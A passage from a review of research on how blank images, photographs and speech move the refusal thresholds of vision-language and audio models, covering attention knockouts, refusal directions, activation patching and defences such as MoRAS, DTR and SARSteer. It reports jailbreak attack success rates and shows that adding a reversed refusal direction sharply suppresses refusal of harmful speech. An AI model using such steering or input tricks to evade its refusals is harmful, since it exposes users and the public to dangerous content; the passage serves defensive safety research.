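Written instructions have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 text models eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly or to refuse unsafe requests. Every model had a lower threshold c when told to refuse than when told to answer, on average 0.30 against 0.55, while changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions lowered c further without reliably improving d′. A blank image moved c by more than this difference of 0.25 in 14 of the 22 settings, although the models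 and requests were different. Gupta and Tanwisuth also caution that d′ describes a model's refusals and does not directly measure whether it recognises harm. A model can recognise harm and still have a low d′ if its harm and refusal signals are separate.

### Content, size and length

Photographs had mostly the same effect as the blank image, which suggests that the whiteness of the canvas was not responsible. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from a single photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from twenty photographs. The average size of the shift was also nearly the same. Exceptions included Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the twenty photographs, and GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, which went from −0.05 to −0.54. The photographs were unrelated to the requests, so these results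 do not contradict Wei and colleagues, who found more harmful answers when a picture illustrated the harm.

In a second run, the researchers varied the size and number of blank images in 17 of the settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift. The images took up between 194 and 4,160 positions. Changing their size or number never reversed the direction of a clear shift. In 11 of the 12 settings where a smaller image was possible, the smallest one produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift. Qwen3-VL-2B shifted by +0.76 with 194 positions and by +0.77 with 3,074.

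That result is hard to explain by image positions drawing attention away from the request. By the mixing formula given earlier, if each image position had the same attention score, an image that received a tenth of a head's attention at 194 positions would receive almost two thirds at 3,074. MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off fit this account better, because its shift grew from −0.74 to −1.22 as the image got larger.

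The researchers also replaced the image with neutral filler text that took up the same number of positions. In nine of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in two more it moved it the opposite way. With reasoning on, GLM-4.6V-Flash's threshold shifted by −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the filler. Length cannot explain the image's effect in these 11 settings.

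In the other four settings, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image or further:

| Setting | Blank image | Filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | −0.86 | −0.73 |

The researchers conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the image from that of the added length in these three models. However, the filler came before the request and the image came after it. When they also tested filler after the request, the image had a clearly larger effect than the filler in Gemma 3 and in InternVL3.5 with reasoning off. Length therefore remains a serious alternative explanation mainly in the other two settings. In InternVL3.5 with reasoning on, the filler had a larger effect than the image in both positions. In MiMo-VL,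 filler before the request had slightly less effect than the image, and filler after it had about the same effect. The researchers did not test the matched filler on two other models with clear but small shifts, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B. In the first run, unmatched filler shifted both models more than the image did, so length may be the cause there too.

### Four tests inside the models

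Zhao and colleagues place much of the refusal decision in text models at the fixed marker after the user's request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* describes four tests of whether a blank image acts at this late stage.

The first uses only the order of the input. Because no position can attend to later ones, an image placed after the request leaves the hidden states at the request's positions unchanged in every layer. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. So the image can shift the threshold without changing how the model encodes the request's words or any harm signal that Zhao and colleagues' method would read at the end of the request. The judgement of harm could still change at later positions, and the researchers make no claim about whether it does.

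The second test is an attention knockout. In five models, the researchers prevented every position after the image from attending to it, in all layers. The image's positions stayed in the input, so nothing else changed place. The table gives refusal rates, from 100 harmless requests for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct and from about 650 requests of each kind for the others:

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Image blocked |
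|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking the image moved refusal back towards the text-only rate in every row, although the result for Kimi-VL is too weak to count. With the image blocked, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 27 of the 37 requests it had refused only because of the image, but just three of the 45 it had refused with or without the image. Blocking the image in the model's first, second or third group of nine layers lowered refusals by 10, 10 and 15 points respectively, and blocking it in the last nine made no clear difference. The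 model therefore uses the image through most of its depth.

The knockout did not restore the text-only refusal rates exactly. On harmless requests, MiMo-VL's rate was still 10 points higher than with text alone, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was nine points higher. The image's content cannot be the cause, because the knockout blocks every later position from accessing the image, so its content cannot reach the reply. The researchers suggest that later positions may behave differently because the image still shifts them further along the input, or that the block itself disturbs the model. They had no control to distinguish between these explanations.

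The remaining effect in the two LLaVA checkpoints is more puzzling, and the study doesn't explain it. Blocking attention to the image should cut it off completely there too, yet the Clean checkpoint stayed looser than with text alone and the Mixed one stayed stricter. Shifting the request's position seems unlikely to cause this on its own, because filler text of the same length also shifts the request and barely changed either checkpoint's behavior. A useful control would be to insert filler text and block attention to it in the same way.

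By the signal detection formulas, the block undid about 60% of the threshold shift in the Clean checkpoint. It also raised d′ from 1.1 to about 1.5, because it restored far more refusals of harmful requests than of harmless ones. In this checkpoint the image comes before the request, so the block also changes how the model processes the request's words, and we cannot tell at which stage d′ improves.

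In the third test, the researchers computed a refusal direction for each of the five models with Zhao and colleagues' method and read the hidden state along it at the last position of the input. They estimated from text-only requests how this refusal signal relates to actual refusals, and then predicted the image's effect from the signal alone. The results are for harmless requests:

| Model | Observed change in refusals | Change predicted from the signal |
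|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +27.6 points | +15.4 points |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 points | −13.3 points |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 points | −50.8 points |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +19.0 points | −2.1 points |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 points | −0.2 points |

In the first three models, the signal had already moved in the right direction before the reply began. In the other two, it did not move with the image, although refusals rose by 15 to 19 points. In Kimi-VL, the signal separated refused from answered text requests with an AUROC of 0.94, so a poor signal cannot be the reason there. The image may act along some other direction in that model, or only after the reply has started. The overestimate for MiMo-VL also suggests that a relation fitted on text may not hold when an image is present.

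The fourth test is the stricter one mentioned earlier, in which researchers transplant the image's shift. They took the average change that a blank image makes to the hidden state at the last position of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, in layer 18 of 36. Then they added it to requests without an image and subtracted it from requests with one. A random direction of the same size served as the control. The figures are refusals out of 100 harmless requests:

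| Input | No change | Image's shift | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, vector added | 44 | 65 | 39 |
| Blank image, vector subtracted | 81 | 64 | 79 |

Adding the shift produced 21 more refusals with no image in the input, and subtracting it removed 17 of the refusals with an image. The random direction made no clear difference in either case. This is good evidence that the hidden state at the last position carries part of the effect in this model. The shift accounts for about half of the image's 37 extra refusals. The rest may come through other positions or through layers after the eighteenth, since blocking attention to the image in layers 18 to 26 also reduced refusals.

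The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with and without the image, so the researchers could not measure an effect on those requests, and we do not know whether the added vector changes d′. An experiment on a different decision gives some reason to expect that the vector mainly moves the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models recognize when using a tool is warranted. They added a fixed direction, taken from each model's own activations, to its hidden states. This changed how readily the models called a tool but did not significantly change how well they distinguished the cases that warranted one. In one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of requests that led to a tool call rose from 37% to 55%.

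### How much depends on the text

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that a vision-language model's refusals depend primarily on the text, not the image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls this conclusion incorrect, because a blank image alone changed refusal in 17 of 22 settings.

There is solid evidence that text matters for refusal. Most of the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* refused openly harmful requests about equally often with and without an image. The researchers also put harmful content in the image and asked a neutral question about the steps of the activity it showed. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the image was a harmful scene, and from 61% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as written words.

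The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible. They used a probe trained on each model's own refusals to select candidates, then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests and kept those where this made refusal less likely. With text requests, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model. Setting all of these to their safe averages lowered refusal of harmful requests by an average of 43 points across all the image conditions. The same search with harmful images found zero to nine neurons, which had almost no consistent effect on new requests. In some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, changing the neurons found with text requests mostly removed standard refusal phrases, but the model still declined in other words.

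These neurons are good evidence that models refuse through a mechanism that developed for text. They do not rule out an effect from images, because a blank image could change refusal by altering the inputs to these same neurons.

The choice of requests also made a threshold shift hard to see. The researchers kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as text, and drew their safe requests from a pool that models answered more than 95% of the time. Refusal rates therefore had little room to rise on harmful requests or to fall on safe ones. Some shifts are still visible. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6% on harmful requests and from 6.1% to 15.3% on safe ones, which is a threshold shift of about +0.6 under the formulas. The same calculation gives almost +0.5 for Gemma 4 31B, although its refusal rates changed by less than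 four points in either set. The researchers note Qwen3-VL-2B as an exception and limit their conclusion to requests that most models refuse as text.

The two studies disagree more about how to summarize the facts than about the facts themselves. The claim that the image does not matter is wrong for borderline requests, where many models' decisions are easily changed. Most of the blank-image data also support the claim that the text matters more. With text alone, the Clean LLaVA checkpoint refused harmful requests 41 points more often than harmless ones that sound similar, and adding the image lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 32.5 points. The image has a smaller effect than the wording, but one large enough that a refusal rate measured on text alone may not hold once a user attaches any picture.

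### What makes a model stricter or looser

The researchers do not explain why an image makes one model stricter and another looser. The best clue is the difference between the two LLaVA checkpoints, which share an architecture and most of their training data. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) created both in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They found that LLaVA's training data contained harmful examples, such as sexual content and successful attempts to get round refusals, and made the Clean checkpoint by retraining without the examples they had identified. For the Mixed checkpoint, they added about 3,000 new examples, all with images. About two thirds of these pair an image with an unsafe instruction or show a harmful image, and the right response is to decline or explain the danger.

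A simple explanation is that each model learned which kind of response usually accompanies an image. Images nearly always come with helpful answers in LLaVA's ordinary training data, but usually come with refusals in the added safety data. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, saw a similar effect after training two newer models on the same safety data. Adding a white image to safe requests raised refusals from 17.6% to 42.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 38.0% to 48.7% in InternVL2.5-8B.

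Ding and colleagues blame the example replies, most of which are brief refusals beginning with an apology. When they replaced these with replies that begin with reasoning about the danger, Qwen2-VL responded correctly to 91% of safe requests with related images, up from 64%. They did not repeat the white-image test with the new replies. The effect also varies between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B still responded correctly to at least 95% of these safe requests after training on the original replies. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same refusals, some with images attached and others without.

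Later training seems to affect whether a blank image makes other models stricter or looser, too. With a blank image, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the Thinking version, which developers trained to reason before answering, became looser. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with reasoning on, but training cannot explain this difference because the weights were the same. Filler text had the same two effects in that model, so the reversal may have more to do with how the model handles long inputs when reasoning than with images.

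## Tracing the path from image to safety verdict

Tests with a blank image cannot show why models overlook dangers that only the picture conveys. For example, whether it is safe to cross a road depends on the colour of the traffic light, but neither a photograph of the light nor the question is harmful by itself. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) traces how information about such a hazard reaches a model's safety verdict and where it gets lost.

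### Pairs that differ in one detail

Their benchmark, SSU-Bench (for "Safe + Safe → Unsafe"), contains 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs. In a text pair, two requests share an image and differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. In an image pair, the request is the same and the images differ in one small region where, for example, a light turns red or a crack appears in a helmet. The researchers made the unsafe images with a generative editor, which also altered other parts of the picture, so they pasted only the region with the intended change into the safe image. This region covers a median of 2.65% of the picture.

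Two annotators checked that every image and every request was harmless on its own. But when shown the images without requests, Gemma 3 12B judged 23 of the 60 images from unsafe pairs to be unsafe, compared with five for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and four for InternVL3-8B. Excluding the pairs with those images hardly changed the tracing results.

Each image pair also has a perception question about the edited detail, such as "Is the traffic light red?" Comparing the model's answer with its safety verdict distinguishes a failure to identify the detail from a failure to treat it as dangerous.

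The models received a fixed instruction to act as a safety classifier and answer "Yes" if the image and request were safe together and "No" if they were not. This verdict differs from a spontaneous refusal. Text models have separate signals for harm and refusal, so a model could judge a request unsafe when asked to classify it but still comply with it otherwise. The experiments therefore trace how models judge hazards and bear on refusal only indirectly.

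The three models answered the perception question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-VL gave the right safety verdict on both images in only 28 pairs, InternVL3 in 15 and Gemma 3 in 23. Together, the models judged an unsafe image as safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of these they answered the perception question about that image correctly. A habit of answering "Yes" cannot explain these correct answers, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe image. Gemma 3 more often made the opposite error, judging 22 safe images as unsafe and 15 unsafe images as safe.

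However, perception questions such as "Is there a fork inside the toaster?" specify exactly what to look for. The 61 correct answers are good evidence that the information reached the backbone in a usable form, but they do not establish that the model picked out the fork while judging safety.

### From the traffic light to the last position

To find where the verdict forms, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching. In the traffic-light pair, they would run the model on both images and save its hidden states. They would then run it on the red light again, but replace the states at chosen positions in one layer with those from the green light. If P is the probability of the verdict "safe", then

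recovery = (P_patched − P_red) / (P_green − P_red)

Suppose P is 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the red light, and patching raises the red light's value to 0.7. The recovery is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patched states are enough to produce the other verdict in full.

In the early layers, most of the difference between the two runs is at the image positions that cover the light. These make up only about 4% of the image positions, but patching them in Qwen2.5-VL gives a recovery of 0.57, averaged over the image pairs the model judged correctly and the layers before the verdict reaches the last position. Patching all image positions raises recovery to 0.90 because the image encoder spreads some of the difference to other parts of the picture.

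In the middle layers, the difference appears in the text after the image (the request and the fixed markers around it). This text is the same in both runs, so its states can differ only through attention to the image. Average recovery from patching this text peaks at 0.59 to 0.94, depending on the model.

Up to this point, patching the last position does almost nothing, with an average recovery of 0.01 to 0.03. Then recovery rises sharply and averages 0.91 to 0.96 over the remaining layers. The researchers call the first layer where it exceeds 0.5 the handoff layer. The table gives average recoveries for image pairs and the handoff layer for both kinds of pair:

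| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Recovery from as many random image positions | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Recovery from all image positions | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Layers in the backbone | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Handoff layer, image pairs | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, text pairs | 45 | 19 | 26 |

The effects of changing a word and changing an image region reach the last position at almost the same depth. The handoff for the perception question also occurs within two layers of these depths, so this route is not specific to safety.

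Attention knockouts confirmed that the image affects the verdict mainly through the text after it. The researchers blocked connections and measured how much of the gap between the two verdicts remained. Blocking the last position from attending to the image left at least 92% of the gap, even when the block covered every layer. Blocking the text after the image from attending to it left only 24% to 56%, although this block covered just four to eight layers. Blocking the last position from attending to that text, in windows around the handoff layer, left 32% to 73%. A knockout that covered only the last position would therefore have made the image seem almost irrelevant. The knockout with a blank image avoided this problem because it blocked every position after the image.

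The patching results come from pairs that the models judged correctly, so they show how a correct judgement forms. The same three stages appeared in two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

### One direction for words and pictures

At the handoff layer, the researchers computed a "verdict direction" by subtracting the average last-position state of the unsafe inputs from that of the safe ones. Adding this direction to the state of an unsafe input changed the verdict about as fully as patching did, while random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%. A direction computed from text pairs also changed the verdicts on image pairs, and vice versa. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92. When the researchers removed the direction in five layers around the handoff, at most 28% of the gap between the verdicts remained.

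Since "Yes" meant safe, the direction might only have favoured the word "Yes". To check, the researchers inverted the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe, and added the original direction at the handoff layer. InternVL3 followed the inverted instruction too poorly for the test, but in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 the direction still moved the verdict towards safe, now expressed as "No", in 110 of 112 pairs. Adding it a few layers later favoured "Yes" instead, so the model seems to form the judgement before converting it into a word. By contrast, the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues tested seemed to promote words of denial whatever the question.

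Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also let the models answer the requests normally, without the safety instruction. Moving the states towards "unsafe" raised the share of answers with a safety warning from 42–53% to 60–82%. Moving them in a random direction gave 46–48%. The "unsafe" direction therefore affects more than yes-or-no verdicts, although a warning is not a refusal. These figures also combine answers about safe and unsafe images, so we do not know whether the models became better at warning when it was appropriate.

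### Where hazards get lost

The researchers then examined 59 cases in which a model had identified the hazard when asked but judged both images safe. At the edited region, the hidden states differed between the two images as much as in correctly judged pairs. In the text after the image, the difference was only 9% to 20% as large. When the model was asked the perception question instead of the safety question, the difference in that text was 75% to 85% of the usual size.

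The hazard is represented at its place in the picture but is largely missing further along, as we would expect from a failure of attention. The attention weights are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen2.5-VL, the text after the image usually gave the edited region attention in proportion to its size when the model judged the pair correctly, but only about half as much in the missed cases. In two of the three models, the region in missed cases also received less attention when it showed the safe version. The scene and the request therefore seem to determine where attention goes more than the hazard does.

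Because these are correlations, the researchers tested the idea by strengthening attention. They first multiplied the attention weights from the later text to the known location of the edit by 16, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This recovered 19 of the 59 hazards, while applying the same change to random image positions recovered 10.

A practical method cannot know the region in advance. The researchers therefore gave each image position v a score for how far it would push the later text towards "unsafe" if the attention heads read nothing else:

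score(v) = Σ (W_O W_V x_v) · d

Here x_v is the state that enters a layer's attention step at v, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that turn it into the heads' output. The vector d is the average difference that hazards make to the later text in correctly judged pairs. The sum runs over the layers up to about the handoff. The method multiplies the attention weights of the top 10% of image positions by 32. If these positions together received 1% of a head's attention before, they now receive 0.32 / (0.99 + 0.32), or about 24%.

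The researchers chose the settings on one half of the image pairs and tested them on the other. Across the three models, the results were:

| Method | Missed hazards recovered, of 59 | Pairs judged correctly, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 66 |
| Strengthen all image positions | 12 | 77 |
| Strengthen random image positions | about 14 | about 74 |
| Steer the last position towards "unsafe" | 14 | 66 |
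| Shift the decision threshold | 18 | 78 |
| Strengthen the selected positions | 32 | 93 |

Part of the improvement comes from the models judging more images unsafe in general, since even strengthening random positions recovered some hazards. Steering gained nothing overall because it lost as many correct pairs as it gained. Strengthening the selected positions did better than shifting the threshold and caused a similar number of new false alarms, 15 among 142 safe images compared with 12. The models' scores also ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones slightly more reliably, with AUROC rising by 0.01 to 0.05.

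Strengthening the same positions after the handoff recovered only one hazard, as we would expect if information from the image has to reach the later text before the verdict forms. This is strong evidence that weak attention causes many of these misses, although 27 of the 59 hazards remained undetected.

The method also worked with the same settings on MSSBench, a benchmark of 600 image pairs that show two different situations, rather than an original and an edited version. With the method, the three models together detected 274 more of the 1,800 unsafe images and wrongly flagged 57 more of the 1,800 safe ones.

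### Putting the picture into words

Park and Choi (2025), in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, had earlier made a similar diagnosis in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model how to make the item in the image and varied only the picture, which showed either an ordinary object, such as a chair, or a weapon or explosive. The model's attention from the words of the question to the object was weak. The hidden states at the last position also differed little between the two kinds of picture, when the distance between the group averages was compared with the spread within each group.

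Adding a written safety prompt alone did not improve the separation. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture, written by the model itself, improved the separation and increased attention to the object. Adding the safety prompt to the description helped further. These results do not show that attention was responsible, because the description also names the hazard in words, and the backbone learned to refuse from words. But removing the image and keeping the description reduced the separation, so the words do not account for all of it.

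Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, develop the resulting defence further under the name MoRAS. It adds the description and a safety prompt to the request and has the model generate the first three tokens of a reply. It then measures how similar the predicted tokens are to those of typical refusals, and converts this similarity S into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (S − S₀)))

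The constants come from 100 example requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, S₀ is 0.712 and k is about 16, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a risk of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.03. The model then answers the original request, without the added text, while MoRAS changes the final-layer state for each of the first three tokens of the reply:

h′ = h + risk × (μ − h)

The vector μ is the average state across refusals of 50 harmful text requests. When the risk is 1, the formula replaces the state with μ, so the reply opens like a refusal whatever the request was. MoRAS therefore works more like a danger detector that can trigger a refusal, and it does not strengthen attention while the model writes its answer.

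Park and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns give attack success rates, and SPA-VL is a set of harmful requests with images:

| Version | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.2% | 59.3% | 40.1% | 30.5 |
| Description and safety prompt only | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 28.6 |
| Full MoRAS | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 30.5 |

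The description and the safety prompt account for almost all of the gain in safety. The risk score and steering mainly restore usefulness by leaving ordinary requests nearly untouched. This requires varying the steering strength between requests. When every request was assigned a risk of 0.75, the MM-Vet score fell to 6.2.

Over-refusal rose moderately. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 7.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 4.0%, and 27.7% of those in OR-Bench's hard subset, up from 23.4%. Both benchmarks consist of text requests, so they are weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless questions paired with an alarming picture.

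### Turning image positions down

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, reduce the influence of the image instead. (They are not the group behind HiddenDetect.) Their method, DTR, multiplies each image position by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen separately for every request. If w is the list of factors, h the original state at the last position and h(w) the state after reweighting, DTR looks for the factors that minimise

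L(w) = d̂ · h(w) + 0.1 ‖h − h(w)‖

The unit vector d̂ points from harmful to harmless text requests, so it is the reverse of the refusal direction. Lowering the first term moves the state towards refusal, and the second term penalises large changes. DTR takes four optimisation steps and can also discard the positions with the lowest factors.

This objective doesn't identify which requests are harmful. DTR relies on the observation that reweighting moved 100 harmful requests much further towards refusal than 100 ordinary ones. The harmful requests came from HADES and the ordinary ones from MM-Vet, so differences in image style may have contributed to this gap.

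DTR reduced the attack success rate on the hardest version of HADES from 80.8% to 9.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 23.1% to 3.5% in InternVL2.5-26B, with GPT-4o judging whether replies were harmful. In Llama 4 Scout, which was already fairly resistant, the rate fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%. The effect on usefulness varied by skill. In a LLaVA model with a Llama 2 backbone, the MM-Vet recognition score stayed at 50.3, while the mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8. DTR also increased response time by about 10%.

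The size of the safety gain depends heavily on how one scores the replies. Jiang and colleagues applied two rules to harmful instructions from VLGuard, the safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built. One rule counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. The other asks GPT-4o whether the reply is harmful. For the LLaVA model with the Llama 2 backbone, the success rates were:

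| Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, safe image | 66.5% → 7.4% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Harmful instruction, unsafe image | 77.6% → 25.5% | 11.8% → 6.8% |

With a safe image, DTR appears to prevent 59 successful attacks per 100 requests under the refusal-phrase rule, but fewer than two under the harmfulness rule. Most replies without a refusal phrase were already harmless, so DTR mainly turned harmless replies into explicit refusals. The paper's main text describes the drop from 66.5% to 7.4% as a reduction in judged harmfulness, but its detailed results list those figures under the refusal-phrase rule. This discrepancy does not cast doubt on the large reductions on HADES, where GPT-4o judged the replies.

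Judging harmfulness alone has a different weakness. Suppressing the positions with the lowest factors made the model refuse more often. Suppressing those with the highest factors, which carry most of the picture's meaning, often made it give a harmless reply instead of refusing. A harmfulness judge counts both outcomes as safe, although in the second case the model may have lost the information it needed to do harm. Turning down all positions equally can have a similar effect. With every factor at 0.1, the model described a man and a dog in a burning building as a man with a torch outside a warehouse.

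### Why less attention and more attention can both help

In LLaVA and MiMo-VL, blocking attention to a blank image restored many of the refusals that the image had removed. In SSU-Bench, models detected more hazards when parts of an image received more attention. These results are compatible because all the evidence of harm was in the request when the image was blank, so the image could only interfere. In SSU-Bench's image pairs, the danger was visible only in the picture, so blocking attention to the picture would have hidden it.

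The mixing formula for a single attention head illustrates the difference. Suppose a head's output has to reach 2.5 along a direction that signals danger before the model reacts, and an image receives 30% of the head's attention. In one request, harmful words contribute 3 and the image is blank, contributing 0. In another, the words contribute 0, and a hazard that receives 1% of the attention contributes 20, while the rest of the picture contributes 0. Changing the attention weights gives these outputs:

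| Attention | Harmful words, blank image | Harmless words, hazard in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Image blocked | 3.0 | 0 |
| All image positions × 32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only the hazard × 32 | no hazard to strengthen | 4.9 |

Without intervention, the model misses the danger in both requests. Blocking the image lets it detect the danger in the first request but makes the danger in the second impossible to detect. Strengthening the whole image obscures the harmful words in the first request and barely helps with the second, because it strengthens the background along with the hazard. This may be why strengthening all image positions recovered only 12 of the 59 hazards.

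The example does not cover models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, which become stricter with a blank image.

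## Experiments with speech

A spoken request can contain exactly the same words as a typed one. If a model refuses the typed request but answers the spoken one, the wording cannot be the reason, although the model may have misrecognized the speech. Researchers can therefore use speech to change how a request enters the model without moving its harmful content into an image.

In early audio models, speech could weaken refusal considerably. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, list the share of harmful questions that three generations of Qwen models answered harmfully:

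| Model | Typed question | Spoken question with typed instruction | Spoken question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% | 56.7% | not supported |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1% | 10.0% | 8.6% |

Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to spoken questions far more often when the prompt included a typed instruction to respond to the recording. Without the instruction, it gave them less often than it did for typed questions, so speech alone does not explain the increase. Speech did not weaken refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that recent models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% with English text to 92.1% with clean audio.

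### Directions computed from spoken requests

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to increase refusal of harmful speech by steering. They converted 350 harmful questions from FigStep into speech and had a language model rewrite each one as a similar but harmless question. For instance, a question about making a fake bank statement became a question about obtaining an official one. They used 100 pairs to compute directions and 250 to test them. Every recording came with the same typed instruction, which asked for detailed steps.

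They began with two directions computed from the hidden states at the last position:

h2s = mean(harmless) − mean(harmful)

c2r = mean(harmful and refused) − mean(harmful and answered)

They added a tenth of one of these vectors to the hidden states as the model wrote its reply. A judge model then decided which replies were harmful:

| Model | No steering | h2s added | c2r added |
|---|---|---|---|
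| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% |

Lin and colleagues count both methods as failures. But h2s is the refusal direction r with its sign reversed, and adding the reversed vector promotes compliance, as *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) notes. We would therefore expect more harmful answers if the direction worked. In Qwen3-Omni, adding h2s cut refusals of harmful speech from 91.6% to 31.2%, a large steering effect in the unwanted direction. The natural follow-up is to subtract the vector.

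The sign does not explain every result. On AJailBench, a set of recordings altered to defeat refusal, h2s lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 48.8% to 38.5%. Testing a random vector of the same length would help show how much of each change depends on the direction.

The failure of c2r is more informative because the vector has the right sign. It raised the rate of harmful answers in four of the five models. In the fifth, Voxtral, that rate fell, but refusals of harmful speech also fell, from 43.2% to 36.0%, so the improvement did not come from more refusals. One possible reason is that refused and answered questions also differ in topic, so the vector may partly encode topic. Another, in Qwen3-Omni, is a shortage of examples. That model refused more than 90% of harmful questions, so its average for answered questions probably rests on fewer than ten. A shortage of examples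 cannot explain the failure in Qwen2-Audio, which refused 62% of the test questions.

### What a gap in a plot means for steering

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the hidden states that speech produces. They plotted these states with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay together. In Qwen2-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions overlapped in an early layer and separated in a middle one. Spoken harmful and harmless questions were already separate in the early layer and stayed separate. They concluded that harmful and harmless speech share no region of the space, which leaves no valid path for steering.

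This conclusion does not follow from the plot. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not distances or directions, so the width of a gap means little. However far apart the two groups are, adding r, the difference between their averages, to the average harmless state gives exactly the average harmful state. An experiment is needed to show whether the later layers then produce a refusal. Harmful and harmless typed questions are also well separated in the middle layers, where steering does work.

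The supporting statistic, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has a similar weakness. CKA compares the internal pattern of two sets of states, for example whether questions that are close together in one set are also close in the other. Lin and colleagues report a value of 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech and 0.67 between harmful and harmless text. But CKA first subtracts each set's average, so it ignores the difference between the averages, and h2s consists only of that difference.

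The plots in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) look different. They show final-layer states from the same model, Qwen2-Audio, for 350 harmful questions and a harmless counterpart of each. The boundary between harmful and harmless questions was tighter for speech than for text. In the older Qwen-Audio, spoken harmful and harmless questions were mixed together.

Yang, Qu and colleagues treated that mixing as a fault and trained Qwen-Audio to move harmful spoken questions towards a refusal state and harmless ones away from it. After training, the two kinds of question formed separate clusters. Harmful answers fell from 56.7% to 7.5%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%. These researchers regard separation as a sign of safety, while another group regards it as an obstacle to steering. The two groups plotted different layers and used different harmless questions,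 so their plots need not contradict each other, but they do not establish that speech states resist steering.

### A direction from a typed refusal

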